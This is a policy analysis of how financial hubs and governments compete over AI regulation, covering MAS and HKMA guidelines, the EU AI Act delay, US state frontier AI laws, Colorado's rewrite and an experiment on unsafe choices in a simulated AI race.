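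Much depends on which laws ministers can't relax. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026 (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the opposition peer Earl Russell asked whether ministers could ever modify safety obligations in the sandbox. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the sandbox would have safeguards. The July pamphlet promises time limits, regulatory oversight and the power to stop a test, but it doesn't list any law that ministers could never relax. Canada's regulators made their exemptions permanent because the platforms couldn't comply. Britain's ministers would have to show that a change was safe, but they would be judging tests of a policy they had introduced to promote growth.

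## How do London, Singapore, Hong Kong and other hubs compete over AI?

Financial hubs want their banks and insurers to use AI, and they want AI companies to open offices in the city. Financial regulation mostly affects the first aim. In October 2026, Singapore and Hong Kong both set out further expectations for banks that use AI, eight days apart. American AI companies have been choosing Singapore over Hong Kong, mainly for reasons that have little to do with how strict either city is.

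### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026, after a consultation that began the previous November. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management from 7 October 2027. The more laborious part, on controls over each AI system and on staff skills, follows a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

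According to *From principles to practice*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Hogan Lovells, a Singapore bank that buys an AI model to screen small-business loan applications would have to add it to an inventory of its AI uses and then rate its risk. The rating depends on how much harm a failure could do, how complex the technology is and how far the bank relies on the model without human checks. A model that rejects applicants by itself would therefore get a higher risk rating than one that sorts them for a loan officer.

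The rating determines how much testing, explanation and human oversight the model needs. The bank would also have to consider how open the supplier is about the model's risks, and document the model well enough for an auditor to understand how it works. The bank's directors and senior managers answer for the whole arrangement. If the model fails, the bank can't pass the responsibility to the supplier. MAS kept this point in the final version, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

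MAS guidelines aren't legally binding, but MAS can count a firm's failure to follow them against it when assessing how risky the firm is. Hogan Lovells expects inspectors to start checking whether firms follow them. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* called the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but detailed enough to require major compliance work. A firm that barely uses AI needs only basic policies.

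### What the other hubs require

According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Hong Kong has no law dedicated to AI, so banks work within general banking rules and regulators' guidance. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) published principles for banks' use of AI in 2019 and added a framework built on accountability, resilience and trust on 15 October 2026. Compliance Week's *Hong Kong regulator sets accountability, resilience, trust rules for bank AI* (2026) describes the framework as a response to banks' faster adoption of AI. The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026) reports that Raymond Chan, the HKMA's head of enforcement, told a conference that it would never accept banks blaming a machine for a failure of internal controls.

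The table compares these rules with those in London, New York and Dubai at the start of 2026.

| Hub | Regulator and main document | Does it bind? | Testing | Accountability | Outside suppliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | MAS, Guidelines on AI Risk Management, October 2026 | No, but MAS considers it in supervision | In proportion to the risk of each use | Board and senior management | The firm remains responsible for bought-in AI |
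| Hong Kong | HKMA, AI principles of 2019 and framework of October 2026 | No, but supervisors expect banks to follow them | Rigorous validation before use, then monitoring | Board and senior management | Banks must oversee their vendors |
| London | Prudential Regulation Authority, model risk principles for banks, 2023 | No, but they rest on binding rules about managers' duties | Independent validation, with more for important models | A named senior manager | Bought-in models need validation too |
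| New York | State Department of Financial Services, letter on AI and cybersecurity, October 2024 | The letter adds no duties, but the cybersecurity regulation it explains binds | Yearly attempts to break into the firm's systems, plus risk assessments that cover AI | The top executive and the head of information security sign a yearly statement | Checks on a vendor's security before it gets access |
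| Dubai | Data protection commissioner of the Dubai International Financial Centre, Regulation 10, 2023 | Yes | Certification for high-risk commercial uses | A designated officer for high-risk uses | Duties fall on both the firm that uses a system and the one that runs it for it |

The documents differ in subject as well as strictness. New York's letter is about security, so it barely addresses whether a model judges borrowers fairly, although the same department issued separate guidance to insurers on unfair discrimination in 2024. The largest New York banks also answer to federal supervisors, whose guidance on testing models dates from 2011. Dubai's regulation is the only document in the table that was written specifically for AI and has the force of law, though most people would expect Dubai to be permissive. It covers only systems that process personal data.

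Singapore, Hong Kong and London have similar basic expectations for banks' use of AI. A bank in any of them needs to know which models it uses, test the important ones more heavily, put someone senior in charge and take responsibility for models from suppliers. The expectations are similar partly because regulators draw on the same international work. For example, the HKMA's *Priorities for 2026 and Beyond* includes plans for guidance on suppliers based on the Basel Committee's new principles.

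### Existing rules or new ones?

Banks have generally argued that regulators should apply the rules they already have. ASIFMA (2026), a lobby group for banks and investment firms in Asia, told the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) that oversight should depend on how a firm uses AI and what effect it has. It asked MAS to rely on existing frameworks, such as its guidelines on technology risk, so that firms wouldn't have to run parallel processes for the same system. For instance, a bank that already reviews the security of its payment software would gain little from having a second committee review it when a supplier adds an AI feature. ASIFMA wanted new governance structures only where absolutely necessary.

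Britain's Financial Conduct Authority took a similar line, saying in 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI because its existing rules on treating customers well and on senior managers' personal responsibility already applied. AI also changes quickly, so a detailed rule could be out of date before firms finished complying with it.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee disagreed with at least part of this in January 2026, after an inquiry into AI in financial services. More than three-quarters of British financial firms were already using AI, and the committee thought the authorities' wait-and-see approach exposed consumers and the financial system to serious harm. Some of its evidence described uncertainty about how existing rules applied to AI. For example, senior managers must take reasonable steps to prevent harm, but it is hard to know which steps are reasonable when nobody at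 the bank can fully explain a system's decisions.

The committee wanted practical guidance on the existing rules rather than a new AI law, and asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish it by the end of 2026. It also wanted the authority and the Bank of England to test how firms would cope with a shock involving AI. It asked the Treasury to use its power to let regulators directly supervise suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The Treasury had held this power since January 2025 but had not yet used it on any company. The request to the Treasury is the strongest part of the case for going further, because one bank's checks on its own supplier can't deal with the risk that hundreds of banks depend on the same few AI companies.

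The two sides are closer than they sound, since the MAS guidelines also mostly explain how to apply ordinary risk management to AI. MAS gave the industry some of what it wanted, including flexibility over how to comply and up to two years to do so, but it still covered every form of AI and held firms responsible for their suppliers' systems.

A consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms also worked on MAS's handbook for putting the principles into practice, published in March 2026. Their involvement should make the advice realistic, but large firms may have described the kind of compliance that they can easily afford. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reported in November that industry had welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, but that smaller banks may struggle to govern their models. Singapore has left much of the subject of agentic AI (systems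 that carry out tasks by themselves, such as making a payment) for another consultation in 2027.

### What the hubs offer besides rules

AI companies that sell software to banks do not have to follow the MAS guidelines, but the banks will ask them more questions. Governments try to attract these companies in other ways.

More than 40 AI companies opened or announced an office in Singapore in 2026, according to Bloomberg data reported in *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (The Business Times, 2026). They include Anthropic, Mistral AI, Databricks and ElevenLabs. Almost half are American, and most of those chose Singapore for their first office in Asia. An office can be anything from a few salespeople to a regional headquarters. Mistral's is among the larger ones, as the French company is seeking to fill 200 roles in the region.

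Singapore has attracted AI companies with the methods it used earlier for finance, semiconductors and biotech. Officials build relationships with the big AI laboratories overseas and help newcomers find their way around. In October they used the Formula One race to bring together a group of founders, who dined together and met business leaders between races. Several went home with plans for a new office. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its AI guidelines the same month, and there is no sign that they deterred the founders.

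Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, also promotes AI. It set up a Future of Finance Institute this year to speed up the adoption of new technology, starting with AI (MAS, *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance*, 2026). Gan Kim Yong announced further initiatives in November (MAS, 2026). He is chairman of MAS, deputy prime minister and the minister responsible for trade, which ties the regulator unusually closely to Singapore's growth policy.

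The hubs' other attractions include:

- Tax. The main rate on company profits was 16.5% in Hong Kong, 17% in Singapore and 25% in Britain in 2025, and 9% in the United Arab Emirates, with exemptions in its free zones. Low rates matter less than they appear to. The largest multinationals now face a minimum of 15% in many countries, and a start-up that loses money has no profits to tax.
- Visas. Since 2022 Hong Kong has admitted high earners and graduates of leading universities without a job offer. Singapore has a five-year pass for people who earn at least S$30,000 a month, which lets them work for several employers. The Emirates offer some skilled workers ten years of residence.
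- Computing power. Abu Dhabi has the largest ambitions, with plans announced in 2025 for a campus of data centres that would draw five gigawatts. Hong Kong opened a public supercomputing centre in 2024 and subsidises its users.

Local computing power can attract companies that train models, but an AI company that wants to sell to banks in Jakarta or Tokyo can rent computing power elsewhere. Staff and customers probably matter more when such a company chooses where to open an office.

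### Why American AI companies choose Singapore over Hong Kong

Hong Kong ought to be a strong competitor. It has a slightly lower tax rate than Singapore, an established common-law system, a large financial industry and no AI statute. In the Bank of England study of annual reports, its regulator wrote more about growth than any other except Singapore's. If light rules were enough, American AI companies should be opening offices in both Hong Kong and Singapore.

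Some of the leading American AI tools are not available in Hong Kong, although no Hong Kong law bars them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services there or in mainland China. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority can't change that by relaxing a testing rule, because the companies' concerns are about China and American policy. Singapore can host American and Chinese companies, and both want to use it as a base for the rest of Asia.

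This comparison can't isolate the effect of access, because the political changes that make American companies wary of serving Hong Kong may also make them wary of hiring there. But under either explanation, the strictness of financial regulators plays little part.

Singapore's advantage also depends on decisions made in Washington. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *Hong Kong can take the regulatory high road amid US-China AI decoupling* (Tong, 2026), Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities in real time. A bank in Singapore that relied on either model would have immediately lost access to it, even if the bank had carefully followed MAS's advice on suppliers.

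Hong Kong does better with Chinese companies, especially those that want to raise money. The AI developer Zhipu listed there in January. Tong reports that its market value briefly passed HK$1.2 trillion in June, about 25 times its value at listing, after it released a new open-source model and the American order took effect.

### Should Hong Kong compete on higher standards?

Tong, a technology strategist, thinks Hong Kong can take the "regulatory high road" and become a bridge between the American and Chinese AI systems. Looser rules can't bring back the American services, so Hong Kong would lose little by being strict. Good rules might also attract Chinese developers that want customers abroad. A bank in Europe or the Gulf may doubt a model from Beijing or Shenzhen, but approval from a Hong Kong regulator known for testing such models well could ease some of those doubts. Developers would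 then have a reason to submit to the city's rules.

Research on banks gives this idea some support. Foreign lenders favoured countries with strong legal protection, and in Morrison and White's model, sound banks prefer a skilled regulator.

Testing Chinese AI for accuracy or fairness wouldn't resolve the many doubts about who can see the data and who controls the company. Foreign customers would also have to believe that Hong Kong's regulators could reject a politically important mainland company. Winning that trust through high standards would require rules for AI developers or a way to certify their models. Hong Kong has no AI law that provides either, and the HKMA's new framework governs banks that use AI, not developers. High standards are more promising for Hong Kong than low ones, but they probably wouldn't offset the loss of American services.

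### Are the differences big enough to move firms?

Differences in AI rules almost certainly don't yet give banks enough reason to move between hubs. If a bank in Singapore employed 30 people at $200,000 each to list, test and document its AI systems, it would spend $6 million a year. Moving to a hub that required half as much work would save $3 million a year, but moving 500 staff at $100,000 each would cost $50 million, or nearly 17 years of savings. Even capital rules, which can cost a very large bank hundreds of millions of dollars a year, have mostly led banks to move only modest amounts of business.

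These numbers are invented, but the real costs would have to be many times higher to change the answer. Firms also can't easily escape the rules without giving up customers. Most of the rules are tied to the licence, so a bank that moves its AI team from Singapore to Dubai still answers to MAS for the service it provides in Singapore. Digital Policy Alert notes that the Singapore guidelines apply to corporate groups, which should make it harder for a Singaporean bank to avoid them by running its AI through a foreign subsidiary.

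A bank would have a much stronger reason to move business if one hub banned a valuable use of AI that another allowed, such as letting AI agents handle customers' payments when that could save the bank $100 million a year. None of the documents in the table contains such a ban, but regulators are still working out their approach to agents, so competition is more likely to appear in Singapore's 2027 consultation than in the rules issued so far.

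No hub has clearly loosened its AI rules for financial firms in response to another. Singapore and Hong Kong have both asked more of firms over the past year, and Hong Kong published its framework a week after Singapore without presenting itself as the easier option. Cheng (2026), in *Hong Kong and Singapore step up AI push in financial services*, describes both cities as developing their rules while they attract investment. They may have been reacting to the same technology. In June, for example, the HKMA warned banks in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) about cyberattacks that use the most advanced models, and a month later MAS and Singapore's banks formed a taskforce on the same threat.

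Competition could still be keeping the rules softer than they would otherwise be. Singapore chose guidelines over binding rules and gave firms two years to comply, and a regulator with no interest in growth might have been tougher. But MAS has issued similar AI guidance since 2018, when there were far fewer AI companies to attract, so habit explains the choice at least as well. The hubs have competed more openly through sandboxes. Hong Kong's four financial regulators jointly expanded theirs for generative AI in March 2026. Britain's planned powers to suspend laws, modelled partly on Singapore's schemes, come closest to one hub relaxing its rules because of another.

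## Are countries loosening AI safety rules to stay competitive?

Financial regulators decide how banks may use AI, but national and state governments write most of the rules for the companies that build it. Since the start of 2025, several governments have cancelled, postponed or narrowed AI rules, and most cited competitiveness as a reason. Over the same period, three American states passed safety laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

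| Change | Date | Direction | Was competition a cause? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States cancels reporting duties for developers of the largest models | January 2025 | Looser | Stated, but a new president had promised it anyway |
| Britain postpones a bill on the most powerful models | From February 2025 | Looser than promised | Probably |
| Colorado replaces its AI law with a narrower one | May 2026 | Looser | Partly |
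| EU delays and simplifies its AI Act, but adds two bans | July 2026 | Mostly looser | Partly |
| China regulates public generative AI services, then requires labels on AI content | 2023 and 2025 | Stricter | No, though it may have softened the rules |
| California's SB 53 takes effect | January 2026 | Stricter | No, though it may have kept the law light |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect | January 2027 | Stricter | No clear sign |

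The EU and Colorado loosened rules that had not yet taken effect. Those rules mainly concern companies that use AI to make decisions about people or build it into products, while the American and British changes concern the most powerful models.

### The EU's delay

The EU's AI Act puts some of its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Companies that sell these systems have to manage their risks, document how they work and make human oversight possible. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for one group of systems, including software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. They were due to start in August 2027 for another group, including AI that keeps products such as lifts and medical devices safe.

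*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines. The European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

The delay will exempt some products for much longer than 16 months. A company that launches a recruitment tool in November 2027 can keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, until it significantly changes the design. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the later date lets many more products qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

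The EU also loosened some of the rules themselves. Fewer product components now count as high-risk, and machinery moves to a separate set of safety rules. Companies with up to 750 staff get simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines. Employers must still support their staff in learning about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

Other changes made the rules stricter. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The EU's AI Office also became solely responsible for supervising most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company, and it gained clearer powers to inspect companies. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, stayed in place, so the delay gave frontier AI developers little relief on their models.

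EU lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and on countries that had not set up the authorities to enforce the Act. The late standards are a good reason for new dates, because a company can't easily show that it meets an unfinished standard, but they don't explain why the amending law also lowered the caps on fines. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from June 2026, also presents the law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union" and traces it to Mario Draghi's 2024 report on Europe's economic weakness.

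In the EU's delay, "competitiveness" mostly meant helping European companies grow rather than attracting firms that could move elsewhere. The extra relief went to small and medium-sized companies, most of which were unlikely to leave. Regulators competing for mobile firms would have given the most relief to the largest AI companies. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of regulatory competition than the EU's concessions on bank trading, which it made in response to a particular change in American rules.

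### Washington and the states

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump cancelled that order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. Three days later, he told agencies to review everything they had done under it and remove obstacles to American leadership in AI.

Rivalry with China was a stated reason for repealing the order. But Trump's party had promised the repeal during the election campaign, and a president who disliked regulation would probably have done it without a foreign rival. Most of the American cuts in bank capital requirements would probably also have happened without foreign competition.

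The administration and its allies in Congress then tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters argued that the US would lose the AI race to China without the ban (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

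The next attempt came in June 2026, when the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and one safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

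The draft could have made the rules stricter for the biggest developers, since no state requires audits of them before 2028. For other companies, it might only have removed protections. Whether overriding state laws amounts to deregulation depends on what Congress puts in their place. The dispute was still going on in late November 2026, with the privacy group EPIC arguing that neither a president nor a federal agency can cancel a state's AI law (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

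### Colorado's retreat

In May 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state AI law, meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, healthcare and similar matters. The governor, Jared Polis, signed it but wrote to legislators that he worried about its effect on the industry (The Colorado Sun, 2024). The state postponed the law once, then replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it had ever applied.

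Under Colorado's 2024 law, a Denver employer that used software to rank job applicants would have needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires it to tell applicants that it uses the software. If it rejects someone, it has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The applicant can correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, where that is commercially reasonable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and that companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first.

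The new law gives individuals useful rights, but it relies on rejected applicants to notice problems. Someone who receives one rejection can't tell whether the software rejects women more often than men, which the old law would have required the employer to check.

Colorado officials were open about wanting to attract companies. Less than a month after Governor Polis signed the original law, he, the attorney general and the bill's main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. In a letter (State of Colorado, 2024), they said they would consider ways to make Colorado "the most welcoming environment for technological innovation" while preventing discrimination. They also wanted Colorado's rules to match those of other states with large technology industries.

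There is much less evidence that companies were leaving because of the law. Palantir, a data analysis company, moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami in early 2026. Its securities filings had mentioned the AI law as a possible burden, but such filings list many. A chamber of commerce report counted 98 companies that had moved jobs out of Colorado or decided against locating there since 2019, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026). That count begins five years before the AI law existed, and Polis said far more companies were arriving than leaving. Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, called the threats to relocate "a scare tactic".

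Colorado also faced pressure from lobbying and a lawsuit. *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power* (Oduro, 2025) attributes the law's earlier postponement to intensive lobbying by business and technology groups. Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block the law, the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026, and Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, including those behind the EU's agreement to delay its own AI law. That agreement can't have prompted the rewrite, because EU negotiators reached it on 7 May, after Colorado legislators had introduced the new bill. But the European Commission had proposed the delay the previous November, and that proposal may have influenced the legislators.

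The first law also had faults. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026)). Colorado might have narrowed it even if companies couldn't leave the state, because local companies had complained about its cost from the start. I suspect that fear of losing companies made the cuts deeper, but that lobbying and the lawsuit mattered at least as much.

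### Britain's missing bill

The Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. In February 2025, the Guardian reported, citing anonymous sources, that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If the sources were right, this is a clear example of competition delaying a safety rule.

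Britain still had no such bill in December 2026, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His position is consistent with wanting stricter rules but not wanting to adopt them alone, for fear that rivals would undercut Britain.

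### Stricter laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main requirements apply to developers that have trained a very large model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

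New York's RAISE Act has the same revenue threshold and requires published safety plans, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will house the office that oversees the law.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. It became the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

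California and New York have the most to lose if AI companies leave, yet they were the first two states to pass frontier AI safety laws, which is hard to reconcile with a simple race to the bottom. But Illinois, which has far fewer frontier AI developers to lose, adopted the strictest requirement.

However, these laws are cheap to comply with. The leading developers had already published safety plans voluntarily, and the revenue threshold exempts start-ups. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. None of the three laws requires a developer to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

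California and New York also rejected stronger versions of their AI safety rules. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut down their models, and hire outside auditors. He objected that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of how people used them. In his veto message, he also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. New York's legislature had approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation before the governor negotiated them down.

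Competition may therefore have kept these laws lighter, but nobody knows what California would have done if AI companies could not leave. Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 anyway, since some researchers also criticised it, but his veto message shows that he was thinking about the industry's presence in the state.

New York's final law follows California's closely, which suggests copying more than rivalry. It also fits Magnuson's view that states drift towards mainstream rules.

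### China's binding rules

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, though supporters of American deregulation often argue that China will pull ahead if the US regulates. Companies must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government if they offer the public AI services that could influence opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

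Much of this regulation is about political control. It bans services from producing content that threatens the state, and deals less with models that could help someone build a weapon. It is therefore a poor guide to how strictly China regulates the dangers that California's law covers.

Competition may have softened China's AI rules. The April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, required them only to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. Chinese officials said they wanted to balance security with development.

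### Does deregulation defeat itself?

Abiri, a law professor, calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Each country removes its safeguards because it fears the others will, and all of them end up less safe. Abiri argues that this would be a mistake even for a government that cared only about national security, because the case for it rests on three assumptions:

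- A country that moves faster will keep its lead. Abiri replies that AI spreads quickly, and that the gap in performance between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months.
- Regulation slows innovation. Abiri thinks clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and cites research on environmental regulation.
- A faster country is a safer one. Abiri argues that weaker rules make it easier for others to misuse AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, and make it more likely that developers will build systems nobody can control.

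The third argument is the strongest. If an American company releases a model that helps people make biological weapons, Americans are in danger even if the US is ahead of China.

The first argument is weaker. AI systems that score almost the same on a benchmark can differ more in practical use, and a lead of a few months could matter a great deal if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. A government that believes this has reason to value speed even when its lead is short, but also to worry more about safety, since mistakes would be harder to correct.

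Whether strict rules help companies compete depends on the rule. Environmental rules sometimes led companies to find cheaper or better methods, but that doesn't show that AI audits will do the same. American AI companies, which face looser rules, have attracted far more private investment than European ones. But the US was ahead before the EU had an AI law, and its larger capital markets probably explain much of the gap.

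### The case for loosening

Supporters of lighter rules argue that a country that falls behind in AI will also lose influence over how others use it. If the leading companies are all American or Chinese, European regulators may end up overseeing products they had no part in designing. At a summit in Paris in 2025, the American vice president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". Smuha reports that some writers similarly blame the EU's data protection law for making Europe fall further behind in AI.

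Supporters of lighter rules can also point to badly designed laws. The EU set a deadline for its high-risk rules before the standards were ready, and companies that make machinery faced two overlapping sets of safety requirements. Complete Colorado's *Colorado legislature takes up rewrite of poorly crafted AI law* (2026) stresses that Colorado's first law had critics in the technology industry and among the people who wrote it. Correcting rules like these may improve them even if officials describe the change as a way to compete.

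This argument is more convincing for the EU's new deadlines than for the American order of January 2025, which removed a duty to report test results without replacing it. Reporting the results of tests a company has already run takes little work, so removing the duty can't have made American developers much faster.

According to *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025), when countries regulate differently, companies can shift to the more lenient ones, but they also have to deal with many conflicting rules. Groups of countries with similar interests may therefore agree on common rules, although the article predicts that high stakes and conflicting interests will make this difficult. Companies also try to shape the rules in their own favour and can exploit badly designed ones.

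The dispute over American state laws shows why efforts to make rules consistent are hard to separate from efforts to weaken them. A company can reasonably object to 50 sets of rules and ask Congress for a single standard, then lobby for that standard to be weak. Legislators may not know whether the company mainly wants consistency or leniency.

### Could competition make AI rules stricter?

In 2021, Smuha argued that the race to develop AI was also starting a race to regulate it. If the EU requires tests that Japan doesn't, Japanese companies that sell in Europe have to pay for them, while their rivals that sell only in Japan don't. The exporters may then lobby Japan's government to require the tests of everyone. If they succeed, European companies have a head start because they have already adapted to the rule.

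This requires a large market that foreign companies don't want to give up, and it works only if the first country keeps its rule. The EU has now postponed the most demanding part of its AI Act, so other governments have less reason to copy it. The closest match to Smuha's prediction so far is the spread of frontier AI laws from California to New York and Illinois, but there is little sign that exporters' lobbying caused it.

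Smuha also doubted that AI met the conditions under which competition is supposed to produce good rules: governments can change course quickly, companies understand different countries' rules and can move cheaply between countries, and one country's rules don't cause much harm in another. The last condition is least likely to hold when a country exports a dangerous system or uses it against foreigners, because its own voters don't suffer the harm.

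### What players did in a simulated AI race

There is little direct evidence on whether competitive pressure makes people neglect safety. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* with 338 people recruited online. The participants were put in pairs, and each played a company developing a technology.

In every round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and earned more money straight away. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, and players who tied split it.

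Players who won or tied could lose everything if they had chosen unsafe development. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had done so, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race if both players made the same choice every time. I calculated these figures from the rules of the game.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | You safe, rival unsafe | You unsafe, rival safe | Both unsafe |
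| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

With a maximum risk of 60%, two safe players each earn more than twice as much as two unsafe ones, but a safe player facing an unsafe rival earns almost nothing. Safe development is therefore the better choice only for a player who expects the rival to be safe too, and many governments say they expect this.

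The experiment did not support either of the two main predictions the researchers had registered beforehand. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose unsafe development significantly less often than those facing 60%. Players who liked risk in a separate test were not significantly more likely to choose unsafe development.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices made from the second round onwards. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. If a player's rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that the player would do the same rose by 80% to 90%. A player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing it would then have about a 65% chance.

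The finding in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, enough to turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). The estimates also point the other way for players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival. These players were somewhat more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

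Researchers who search their data after their predictions fail will sometimes find patterns by chance, so someone should repeat the experiment with these results as the predictions. The finding about copying is more likely to hold up, because it was stronger and appeared in every version of the analysis. It also matches what economists have found in other repeated games.

Even a reliable result wouldn't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every player had a rival and there was no group without competition for comparison. Players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an accident with a powerful AI system could hurt people in every country.

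Players also differ from governments. They took the part of companies, decided alone, and could lose only a few minutes and a small payment by choosing badly. A government decides over months or years, with advice from officials and pressure from voters, companies and courts, and it can negotiate with its rivals, which the players couldn't do. It also controls the pace of AI development less directly than a player controlled a move, because it sets rules that companies may follow, fight in court or ignore.

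## Can an AI developer escape a safety rule by moving?

A frontier AI developer would escape little of the main safety laws passed so far by moving its headquarters, although governments that loosen AI rules often warn that strict ones will drive companies away. These laws mostly apply based on where a company's customers are. They do much less to constrain models that a company never sells or that it gives away for anyone to copy.

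### What a developer would have to move

A developer could move its legal home, its research staff, its data centres or its customers. The table covers the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

| What moves | Cost of moving | Safety laws it could escape |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal home | Low: paperwork and a shareholder vote | None |
| Research staff | High: relocation, resignations and lost time | New York's law, if the company has no other tie to the state. Perhaps parts of California's |
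| Data centres | Very high for an existing one, little extra for a new one | New York's law, on the same condition |
| Customers | The revenue from them | The EU's law, and New York's if no development happens there |

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies with headquarters in San Francisco. Either could become a Nevada company, as some smaller firms have since 2024. Its directors would then be harder to sue, but its duties under AI safety law would stay the same.

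Research staff are much harder to move. Suppose a developer employs 2,000 researchers and engineers, and spends $15 million a year on compliance by paying 30 other people $500,000 each to do the assessments and reports a state requires. Relocating the 2,000 at $100,000 each would cost $200 million, more than 13 years of savings even if the new state required nothing. Some would also resign and join rivals nearby.

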